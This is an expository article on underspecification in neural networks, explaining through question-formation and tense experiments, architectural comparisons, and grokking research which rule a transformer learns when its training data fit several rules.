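# Which Rule a Transformer Learns When Its Training Data Fit Several: From Syntax to Goals

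## Training data that fit more than one rule

In machine learning, underspecification means that several rules fit the training data equally well. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and those rules may give different outputs only on inputs the system receives after training. How it handles those inputs depends on which rule it learned. Researchers have studied this problem closely in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, using the task of turning an English statement into a yes/no question.

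To turn the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into the question "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", a speaker moves an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as *does*, *can* or *will*) to the front. The statement has two auxiliaries, *does* and *do*, and at least two rules pick out the right one. The hierarchical rule, "move the main clause's auxiliary", depends on phrase structure, the way words group into phrases and clauses. The linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", depends only on word order.

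The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", because the relative clause *who doesn't sing* modifies the subject and puts another auxiliary before the main one. The hierarchical rule yields "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule yields the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) use these sentences to ask how a transformer trained only on questions like the one about the dogs will turn the walrus sentence into a question. The dogs sentence is an ambiguous example, since the competing rules give the same answer on it, and the walrus sentence is a disambiguating example, since their answers differ.

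### Why the training loss cannot choose

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A training program feeds it examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's answers get worse) and changes the weights a little at a time so that the loss falls. Write $P$ for the distribution from which the training examples come, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct output and $\ell$ for the loss on a single answer. A rule $f$ then has the expected loss

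$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of many different rules that come about equally close to the lowest possible $R_P$. This is a problem if those rules behave differently on inputs from outside $P$.

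Question formation is a limiting case. Let $h$ be the hierarchical rule and $l$ the linear one. If the training data contain only ambiguous questions, then $h(x)=l(x)$ for every question the network practises, so $R_P(h)=R_P(l)$ for any loss function. Adding any number of sentences like the one about the dogs would not break this tie. The usual check on a trained network, its accuracy on new examples of the kinds it saw in training (in-distribution accuracy), would not distinguish the rules either.

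Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this with a made-up word in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* Someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*. A learner who favours shape will take the word to mean "triangle", while one who favours colour will take it to mean "blue object". Both meanings fit the example, so neither learner has a reason to change their interpretation.

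DuSell and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* that how simple a rule is depends on how the learner encodes its rules. "Move the first auxiliary" looks short when a sentence is read from left to right, but "move the main auxiliary" may be just as short in a system that already represents sentences as trees of phrases. The claim that learners choose the simplest rule therefore can't predict which rule they will learn unless we also know how they encode rules.

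### The learner

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are whole words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, in proportions that depend on what the vectors contain. A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The attention step has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights, so one head may link a verb to a nearby noun while another links it to the start of the sentence.

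The networks in these studies are tiny by current standards. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used six layers for question formation and four for a companion task on verb tense, with eight heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. If such a network ends up following phrase structure, it has learned to do so from strings of words, without being given sentence diagrams.

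Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, and runs with different seeds can produce different networks from the same data and design. Experimenters therefore train the same design many times with different seeds. McCoy and colleagues ran 100 seeds for each network design, and Qin and colleagues ran 50 for each training set.

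Besides the design and the seed, the experimenter has to choose a training objective, meaning the predictions that count towards the loss. Take the dogs sentence again. The statement, its full stop and a marker that asks for a question make up 11 tokens, and the finished question adds 10 more, for a sequence of 21 tokens, $w_1$ to $w_{21}$. Under the language-modelling objective the network has to predict every token from the tokens before it, and the loss is

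$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{21}\log\frac{1}{p(w_k \mid w_{<k})},$$

where $p(w_k \mid w_{<k})$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct $k$-th token, given all the earlier ones. The sequence-to-sequence objective keeps only the terms from $k=12$ to $21$. The network still receives the statement, but only its predictions of the question count. As Ahuja and colleagues note, language modelling usually goes with a decoder-only transformer, a single stack that handles input and output as one sequence, and the sequence-to-sequence objective with an encoder-decoder, in which one stack processes the input and another produces the output.

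### How the test works

The data are sentences in an artificial fragment of English with a vocabulary of 75 words. To generate them, McCoy and colleagues wrote a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". The sentences are about animals such as newts, yaks and zebras. Every verb has an explicit auxiliary (*does move* rather than *moves*), so there is always an auxiliary to bring to the front of the sentence.

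The training set holds 100,000 pairs of input and output. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues describe, each input is a statement followed by a marker that indicates the task. In half the pairs the output is the statement turned into a question, and in the other half it is a copy of the statement. With three sentence types and two tasks, there are six possible combinations, and the training set omits one of them.

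| Type of sentence | Copy it | Turn it into a question |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause: "My walrus does move." | in training | in training |
| Relative clause on the object: "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." | in training | in training |
| Relative clause on the subject: "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." | in training | withheld |

The copies let the network see relative clauses on subjects before the final test. Without them, a wrong answer might only reflect an unfamiliar kind of sentence, as *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) explains for an earlier version of the dataset. Copying these sentences doesn't show the network how to turn them into questions.

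The training data are ambiguous only about which auxiliary moves, and even there they exclude some rules. "Move the last auxiliary" would turn the dogs sentence into "Do my walrus does move the dogs that wait?", which contradicts the training questions. The data also contain two patterns that McCoy and colleagues count as indirect cues to hierarchical phrase structure. The same prepositional phrases appear after both subjects and objects, and in "my walrus by the yaks does read" the auxiliary agrees with *walrus*, although *yaks* is closer.

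After training, the network is evaluated on two test sets. The in-distribution set contains new sentences from the five combinations in the training data. The generalization set contains 10,000 questions of the withheld type. Generalization accuracy is the share of these questions on which the network's output matches the hierarchical rule.

A network that has learned the linear rule perfectly scores 100% on the in-distribution set. In every question there, the main auxiliary is also the first one, because no clause comes before it, and in the copies there is nothing to move. The same network scores 0% on the generalization set, where every subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary, so the first auxiliary is always the wrong one. A network with the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both sets, as Qin and colleagues explain. A score of 0% is a sign of consistent behaviour, since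 a network that chose between the two auxiliaries at random would get about half the answers right.

McCoy and colleagues found that most of their networks rarely produced the full sentence that either rule predicts, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. They therefore scored only the first word of the question, which is the auxiliary that has moved. This word can distinguish the two rules only if the sentence's two auxiliaries differ, so the generalization set leaves out sentences in which they are the same. It also leaves out sentences in which one auxiliary is singular and the other plural, because a network could get these right by choosing the auxiliary that agrees with the subject, without following the hierarchical rule. With these sentences excluded, a low score points fairly clearly to the linear rule, because most of the networks began the question with one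 of the two auxiliaries more than 98% of the time.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret because a network's output may fit neither rule. In the 2018 experiments of McCoy and colleagues, some networks of an older, simpler type often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the statement.

### The same design for verb tense

A preference for the main auxiliary could be specific to questions. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, reasoning that a general bias towards phrase structure should appear in both. In this task, tense inflection, the network must convert a past-tense sentence to the present. English verbs show number in the present tense but not in the past ("a zebra smiled", "zebras smiled"), so the network must select a noun for the verb to agree with.

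Qin and colleagues give two examples of changing a sentence from past to present tense. In the first, "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" becomes "My zebra behind the peacock smiles". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, *zebra*, and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun, *peacock*. Both rules give *smiles* because both nouns are singular. In the second, the input is "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", and the hierarchical rule still gives *smiles* while the linear rule gives *smile*.

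In the training set, every sentence that the network has to put into the present tense is ambiguous in this way. Sentences whose subject and most recent noun differ in number appear only in the past tense, to be copied unchanged, and there the verb has the same form in the singular and plural. The generalization set consists of such sentences to be put into the present, and the score is the share in which the main verb is correct. As before, a network that always makes the verb agree with the most recent noun scores 100% in distribution and 0% on the generalization set. Networks sometimes produce the wrong verb altogether, but in the experiments of McCoy and colleagues they chose the right verb, regardless of number, at least 87% of the time, and most errors were in number.

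Other constructions can also produce ambiguous training data. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, built a task in which the network has to negate a sentence by inserting *not* before the main verb. In the training sentences to be negated, any adverbial clause comes after the main clause, as in "The bird will sing because the cat will swim", so the main verb is also the first verb. The generalization set puts the *because* clause first.

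### Where the test comes from

In 1971 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "The dog in the corner is hungry" with "The dog that is in the corner is hungry". Two rules turn the first sentence into the correct question: move the first "is" to the front, or move the main clause's "is". Only the second rule works for the second sentence, where the first "is" belongs to the relative clause. Chomsky used this example to argue that children start learning to speak with a preference for rules based on phrase structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

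Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, set out the argument's premises. English speakers end up with the hierarchical rule. To learn it from experience, a child would have to hear sentences for which the rules give different results. But such sentences are so rare that a person might spend, in Chomsky's words, "much or all of his life without ever having been exposed" to them. If these premises are true, the child cannot have learned the rule from experience, and the preference for it must come from the child.

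In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) had thirty children aged three to five put questions to a doll of Jabba the Hutt. An experimenter gave each child six prompts, such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", which the child had to turn into questions. The children made mistakes, which a further experiment examined, but Crain and Nakayama concluded that the results support Chomsky's claim that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules".

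Even these results fit more than one rule. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out to Crain and Nakayama that relative clauses often carry information the listener already has. A child who avoided taking words out of such clauses would ask the same questions as a child with the hierarchical rule. Crain and Nakayama could not rule this out with their data, but they suggested sentences that might, such as "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", where the relative clause does not refer to boys already under discussion.

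Pullum and Scholz disputed the claim that sentences that tell the rules apart are rare. They found it hard to believe that anyone could reach kindergarten without hearing something like "Could the girl who has lost her ticket come to the desk?" They argued that "If you don't need this, can I have it?" also tells the rules apart, since an auxiliary comes before the main clause there too. Legate and Yang (2002) report that in Pullum and Scholz's count of the *Wall Street Journal*, 5 of the first 500 sentences, or 1%, were of this kind. A financial newspaper is poor evidence of what adults say to toddlers, and showing that such sentences occur does not show that a child hears enough of them to learn from. Still, the count shifted the burden of proof back to those who had called such sentences rare without measuring.

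Pullum and Scholz pointed out that if sentences that distinguish the two rules hardly ever come up, some adults may have learned the linear rule without anyone noticing. Similarly, a model could learn the linear rule and still have high in-distribution accuracy, because the test data would rarely include such sentences either.

The dispute about rarity doesn't arise with an artificial learner, because the experimenter chooses its training sentences. In 2007, Robert Frank and Donald Mathis trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. These networks take in a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. McCoy and colleagues describe the results as hard to interpret, because the networks' behaviour depended heavily on which auxiliaries a sentence contained, which neither rule predicts. Experiments on the 2018 and 2020 datasets used the same task with newer networks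 and many more runs.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about how children learn. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that children also have intonation and a visible world to go on, and that the generated sentences are far more uniform than real speech, although the networks in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) did learn from child-directed speech. These limits matter less for the study of machine learning, where the artificial language is an advantage because it guarantees that the training data favour neither rule.

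### Underspecification outside grammar

In the grammar tasks, the experimenter knows both rules beforehand. In most of machine learning, researchers have no list of the possible rules, but the training data still often fit more than one. This also happens in reinforcement learning, where one reward can fit several goals. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such cases in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction, and found evidence of them in all four.

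Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. In a standard model the number of infected people $I$ in a population of size $N$ changes according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number of people still susceptible, $\beta$ the rate of transmission and $D$ the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. The early case counts reveal this difference and nothing else. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten infectious days. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits of this kind that match the early data equally well and predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. Which fit the program returns depends on the value of $D$ from which it happens to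 start its search.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a misleading feature improves the training score. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because the ink carried information about the diagnosis, a network had to use it to get the best possible training score, and we would expect every network trained on those images to have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule would score just as well in training as an unsound one. The sign of such a problem is that networks that look equally good disagree with each other. Question formation is underspecified in this sense, since using the hierarchical rule doesn't lower the network's training score.

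To look for such disagreement, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

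Language models showed the same pattern. The team trained five copies of BERT, a transformer with 340 million weights, on the same large body of text. They then made 20 versions of each copy by training it further to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models differed only in their random seeds, and all did about equally well, with scores that had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The team also measured how strongly each model associated various professions with women, and compared this with the share of women in each profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

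## How architecture tilts the choice

Changing a network's design can change how it typically behaves on unfamiliar inputs, although networks of the same design can also differ because of their random seeds. McCoy and colleagues showed this in 2020 by varying the network while keeping the training sentences fixed, across more than 3,500 training runs.

### Recurrent networks

Their basic design joined two recurrent networks. An encoder reads the statement and summarizes it in a vector called the hidden state, which it updates with each word. A decoder starts from the encoder's last hidden state and produces the output word by word. The team compared three recurrent units, the components that compute each update: simple recurrent networks (SRNs), gated recurrent units (GRUs), and long short-term memory units (LSTMs). GRUs and LSTMs add gates that control how much old information they keep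 from one word to the next.

They also varied the decoder's access to the encoder. Without attention, the decoder has only the encoder's last hidden state, while with attention, it receives at every step a weighted sum of all the encoder's hidden states. In location-based attention, the weights depend only on what the decoder has done so far. In content-based attention, they also depend on the encoder states, as in a transformer. The table gives each combination's median generalization accuracy on questions over 100 runs.

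| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed in distribution | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

None of these components is obviously connected to phrase structure, yet changing them can move the score from almost 0% to 78%. Their effects also depend on each other. Content-based attention scored higher than location-based attention in SRNs but much lower in GRUs.

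The gap between GRUs and LSTMs is surprising, because engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues traced part of it to counting. An LSTM stores information in a cell state $c$, which it updates at word $t$ by

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t.$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the new information $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If all three stay close to 1, $c$ grows by about 1 with every word, so the network can count words. This lets it keep track of positions, which makes a rule about word order easier to learn. A GRU's hidden state can't grow this way because its values stay between −1 and 1.

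To test this explanation, the team divided both gates by $f_t+i_t$, so that the cell state became a weighted average and stayed within the same limits. The median score of LSTMs with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing those limits from the matching GRUs lowered their median score from 78% to 54%.

On tense inflection, every recurrent network that learned the training task made the verb agree with the most recent noun, and no median score exceeded 4%. The GRU with location-based attention, which did best of them on questions, scored 0%, so whatever led it to choose the main auxiliary was specific to questions.

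### Networks built around the parse tree

McCoy and colleagues then built networks whose computation follows a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of how its words group into phrases. The tree encoder combines the vectors for *my* and *yak* into one vector for *my yak*, combines *does* and *giggle* in the same way, and continues up the tree until a single vector represents the sentence. The tree decoder reverses this, splitting each vector into two until every branch ends in a word.

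The median network with trees on both sides scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense inflection. This was the only design that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It also produced 69% of the withheld questions correctly in full, while every other design scored close to 0%.

Tree networks and ordinary GRUs can both represent either rule, but they differ in which one they learn from ambiguous data. When the team added disambiguating examples that supported the linear rule, the tree networks learned it just as well. The GRUs likewise learned the hierarchical rule when the training examples supported it.

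Information about phrases was not enough by itself. The team gave an ordinary GRU the parse as brackets in the text, as in "[[my yak] [does giggle]]", in both the input and the output. The score on questions rose from 1% to 35%, but the score on tense inflection was 0%. Such a network treats a bracket as just another token and still updates one running summary from left to right. "Move the first auxiliary" also fits every bracketed training question, so the training data still fit both rules.

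In a tree network, the same information determines which vectors are combined. The encoder joins the subject to the rest of the sentence in a single step, whether the subject is *my walrus* or *my walrus who doesn't sing*. By then, the auxiliary in the relative clause is already part of the subject's vector, while the main auxiliary is part of the vector for the rest of the sentence. This probably explains why the networks needed the correct tree. When every sentence had the same right-branching tree, which groups the last two words and then adds the others one at a time, the scores fell to 5% on questions and 7% on tense inflection.

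*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison for transformers that predict a sentence together with the brackets of its parse tree. Replacing real parses with uniformly left- or right-branching trees significantly lowered their scores on grammar tests.

The tree decoder behind the 99% score also had the correct parse of the output. The shape of that parse alone may give away part of the answer, because "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" have different trees. Consistent with this, a tree encoder with an ordinary decoder reached only 13%, while an ordinary encoder with a tree decoder reached 90%, although the second combination failed on in-distribution sentences.

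Letting a network learn its own trees did not help either. The Ordered Neurons LSTM limits how its cell state can change, so that some values last for a whole phrase while others change with each word. Its designers meant this to produce an implicit parse. The model scored 5% on both tasks, about the same as an ordinary LSTM.

### The case against transformers in 2021

Transformers compare all the words of a sentence directly instead of compressing them into one running summary, and by 2021 they were doing well on tests of English grammar. But those transformers had learned from huge collections of text, which might have contained many disambiguating examples. Petty and Frank therefore trained small transformers from scratch on ambiguous data and compared them with single-layer GRUs and LSTMs, using ten seeds for each design. The transformers had three layers, four attention heads per layer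 and vectors of 128 numbers.

The median transformer began 0.03% of its questions with the main auxiliary, the lowest score of any architecture. Transformers' scores barely varied across random seeds. GRUs with one form of content-based attention had a median of 32.9%. On tense inflection and negation, both transformers and recurrent networks followed the linear rule.

The fourth task was to translate sentences into a logical notation. In "The boy by the king sees himself", *himself* refers to the boy, but a linear rule that picks the most recent noun gives the king. The training data included sentences with *himself* and sentences with subjects like *the boy by the king*, but none with both. Transformers overwhelmingly chose the king. LSTMs without attention did best, choosing the boy in a median of 65.8% of cases.

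Petty and Frank concluded that transformers owed their grammatical successes to massive training sets, since their architecture showed no helpful bias. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but their experiments used a sequence-to-sequence objective and stopped training early. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) later showed that ordinary transformers can learn the hierarchical rule if trained for much longer, and Ahuja and colleagues obtained the same rule by switching to the language-modelling objective.

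### How a differentiable stack works

A more recent approach gives the transformer a stack, a kind of memory suited to nested phrases, without specifying what the phrases are. A stack is a pile of items with only the top one accessible. A program can push a new item onto the pile, read the top item, or pop it off.

A program could use a stack to parse "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." It would push a note that *walrus* has no verb yet, then push a second note when the relative clause begins and pop it when the clause ends. The note about *walrus* is then back on top when *does* arrives, so the program can identify *does* as the main auxiliary however long the relative clause was.

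Ordinary training can't adjust a hard choice between pushing and popping, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice, and so the loss, unchanged. A differentiable stack avoids this by performing every action partially. In DuSell and Chiang (2023), in *Stack Attention*, this is how the simpler of two designs works, the superposition stack. At each word the network computes a new vector and three weights that add up to 1, for pushing, doing nothing and popping. Let $V_t[i]$ be the $i$-th item from the top after $t$ words. Then

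$$V_t[i]=a_{\text{push}}V_{t-1}[i-1]+a_{\text{keep}}V_{t-1}[i]+a_{\text{pop}}V_{t-1}[i+1],$$

where $V_{t-1}[0]$ stands for the new vector. Suppose that $A$ is on top of $B$, the new vector is $C$, and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The new top item is $0.7C+0.2A+0.1B$, and this is what the network reads.

A single blended stack poorly represents a sentence with several possible parses. In "the newts do see my yak by the zebra", the words *by the zebra* can describe the yak or the place where the newts see it. The nondeterministic stack keeps track of all the possible parses by simulating a pushdown automaton, a machine whose stack actions depend on its internal state and the symbol on top of the stack. When several actions are possible, the simulation follows all of them.

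Each complete sequence of actions is a run, $\pi$, whose weight $\psi(\pi)$ is the product of the weights of its steps. If $v(\pi)$ is the vector on top at the end of the run, the reading is, in simplified form,

$$r_t=\frac{\sum_\pi \psi(\pi)\,v(\pi)}{\sum_\pi \psi(\pi)}.$$

Two runs with weights 0.06 and 0.02 would contribute three quarters and one quarter of the reading. The full version also separates the sum by the automaton's state and top symbol. The number of runs grows exponentially with sentence length, but an algorithm that reuses partial results computes the sum in cubic time.

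DuSell and Chiang replaced the ordinary attention step in the middle layer of a five-layer transformer with one of these stacks. Trained with the usual prediction loss and no parse trees, the network learns when to push and pop. On strings of nested brackets, the superposition version learned to push at opening brackets and pop at closing ones. The nondeterministic version predicted English newspaper text better than an ordinary transformer with slightly more weights, but neither stack consistently improved translation.

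### The first word and the whole question

In November 2025, DuSell and Cotterell tested these stacks on ambiguous data. They trained five models of each kind, with about 200,000 weights each, on the language-modelling objective. They stopped training when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving, so any hierarchical preference would not depend on unusually long training. On question formation, only the transformers mastered the in-distribution examples, although the recurrent networks had the same stacks.

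The researchers scored the models in two ways. First-word accuracy is the probability a model gives to the correct auxiliary at the start of the question, and full-output accuracy is the probability it gives to the entire correct question. The researchers also calculated both probabilities for the outputs the linear rule predicts. The averages for question formation were as follows:

| Transformer | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear | Full output, hierarchical | Full output, linear |
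|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| One superposition stack | 32.5% | 67.5% | 3.9% | 20.2% |
| Two superposition stacks | 69.7% | 30.3% | 16.1% | 22.2% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 73.2% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 1.8% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 86.2% | 13.5% | 19.1% | 6.7% |

The plain transformer's output fits the hierarchical rule better when judged by the first word, but the linear rule better when judged in full. Forming a question involves both putting an auxiliary at the front and removing it from its old place, and a network can get the first step right and the second wrong. For example, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing does move?" would count as correct by its first word, even though the original "does" is still in place.

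The table shows that the plain transformer gives the complete correct question less than 1% of the probability it gives to all questions beginning with the main auxiliary. For questions beginning with the first auxiliary, the complete output of the linear rule gets nearly a third. A network can therefore score high on the first word without having learned the whole hierarchical rule, which casts doubt on earlier results that relied on the first word alone.

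Only the two transformers with nondeterministic stacks prefer the hierarchical rule on both measures. The version with one stack scored 32% on complete questions, though its five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Apart from the tree networks that received correct parses, most earlier models scored 0%. Adding a second stack raised the first-word score but lowered the complete-question score, so the best model depends on the measure.

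Full-output accuracy also has a weakness, since a wrong noun counts as much as a wrong auxiliary. In a German version of the task, the transformer with one nondeterministic stack chose the correct first word essentially every time but gave the complete correct question a probability of only 0.4%. It gave the complete question predicted by the linear rule a probability of about zero too, so the full-output scores are little help in telling which rule it had learned. Even the plain transformer averaged 87% for the correct first word in German and less than 1% for the first word predicted by the linear rule.

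Another task was to turn active sentences into passive ones. The hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, and the linear rule moves the second noun phrase there. All the transformers favoured the hierarchical rule when scored on the noun they moved, but none produced complete outputs that followed it.

On tense inflection, the models again favored the linear rule. In a version where every verb uses a form of *do*, one nondeterministic stack raised full-output accuracy from 14.5% to 41.6%, but 52.1% of outputs still matched the linear rule. On the original version, with verbs such as *smiles*, the stack gave no improvement, and outputs matched the linear rule far more often. McCoy and colleagues count a hierarchical bias as general only if it appears on both tasks, so by their standard stack attention does not provide one.

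### Other ways to build in phrases

Some designs restrict the ordinary attention step instead of replacing it. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, examined a transformer that learns to group neighbouring words and limits attention to words in the same group. The groups grow from layer to layer, forming a tree. Ginn trained the model to detect agreement errors, using only ambiguous sentences. On disambiguating sentences, it scored 66.1 out of 100, against 67.4 for an ordinary transformer.

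Its trees may explain this. A version that Ginn first trained on ordinary English text usually grouped *the* with the following noun, as a linguist would. But when an adjective came between them, it usually grouped *the* with the adjective, which suggests that it was just joining the first two words. It kept relative clauses together in only about 5% of the test sentences.

Supplying correct parses during training works better. *Pushdown Layers* (2023) describes a transformer that records how deeply each word is nested in the parse so far and uses these depths to steer its attention. It learned grammatical patterns from fewer examples than an ordinary transformer, but its training sentences must come with parses.

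In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) added the parse to the loss without changing the architecture. Their method assumes that a phrase's vector should depend as little as possible on the words around it. For a stretch of words from $i$ to $j$, they compare the network's vector at $j$ with its vectors just before $i$ and just after $j$. The closer each pair is to a right angle, the higher the stretch scores as an independent unit.

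The added loss then rewards the correct way of dividing each phrase. "Is very happy" should divide into *is* and *very happy*, not into *is very* and *happy*. If $s(q)$ is the sum of the scores of the two parts when the division comes after word $q$, and $p$ is the correct place, the loss for the phrase is

$$\log\sum_q e^{s(q)}-s(p).$$

The loss falls as the correct division's score rises relative to the others. The researchers obtained the parses from an automatic parser and applied the loss to two of the eight attention heads in one layer, once every 20 training steps.

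With four-layer transformers and four seeds, average first-word accuracy on questions rose from 42.1% to 99.6%, and accuracy on tense inflection rose from 47.2% to 90.4%. The question score settled after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000. These gains are striking because the added loss doesn't specify which auxiliary to move. Like the brackets that McCoy and colleagues added to the text, it only indicates how words group, but it acts on the network's internal vectors. The comparison isn't exact, since McCoy and colleagues used GRUs and much shorter training, and the later experiment did not report full-output accuracy.

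The effect is smaller on natural text. Nandi and colleagues trained 16-layer models on a parsed English corpus, and the added loss raised their score on SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, from 71.9 to 80.0. They cite a score of 82.3 for *Pushdown Layers*, which needs extra computation when the model runs. After training, a model with the added loss runs like an ordinary transformer and doesn't need a parser.

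## How training length changes the rule

Petty and Frank stopped training each transformer once its in-distribution accuracy no longer improved. This is common practice because further training takes time and usually brings little improvement. But experiments on arithmetic gave researchers reason to suspect that the rule a network has learned can still change after its accuracy levels off.

### Late generalization in arithmetic

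In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the transformer trained on half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

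The network answered almost every training example correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalizing to the rest of the table until about step 100,000. By about one million steps, it also got nearly all of those entries right. The team called this late generalization grokking. With batches of 512 examples, the size used in most of the experiments, a million steps is roughly 110,000 passes through the training data.

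Networks trained on less data took longer to generalize. When they learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on training and withheld entries rose together. For some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps even with 95% of the table.

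Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped more than any other training setting they compared. Training with it needed less than half as much data as most other settings. It was not essential, since the million-step run did not use it.

### Why a general solution can win late

A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. It gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into probabilities:

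$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 2 and two wrong answers each have a logit of 0. The correct answer's probability is then 0.79. Doubling all the logits raises that probability to 0.96 and cuts the loss from 0.24 to 0.04, although the network's answer stays the same.

Larger weights produce larger logits, but weight decay pushes the other way. We can write it as a penalty added to the loss:

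$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay, and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that two circuits compete under this loss. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. One memorizes the training answers, and the other computes the operation. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. If the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 and the computing circuit needs 20 to produce the same logits, their penalties are $450\alpha$ and $200\alpha$. Training can then lower the loss by strengthening the computing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even though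 every training answer is already correct.

For the change to come late, the network must also learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the less efficient one. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all inputs and another that was correct only on the training inputs. Training adjusted how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the general table was more efficient but learned more slowly, the test loss fell late. The test loss stayed high when the general table was less efficient, and fell without delay when both tables were learned equally quickly.

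This account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a circuit that computes the operation can handle new examples without storing anything more. Below some critical dataset size, memorizing should therefore be more efficient. The team tested the first step of this argument by training networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. With more examples, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned to add did not.

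The team also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They took networks that had mastered addition modulo 113 and continued training them on a small part of the data. Below a certain amount of data, test accuracy fell to almost zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Further training therefore does not always lead towards the general rule, because memorizing can be the more efficient solution when there is little data.

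### What later work has revised

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason why this is rare. Without weight decay, the logits keep growing until the computer rounds the correct answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then zero, and the network can learn little more from it. When the team replaced the exponential in the probability formula with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had been stuck at memorizing grokked without weight decay. Their weight norms rose substantially, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

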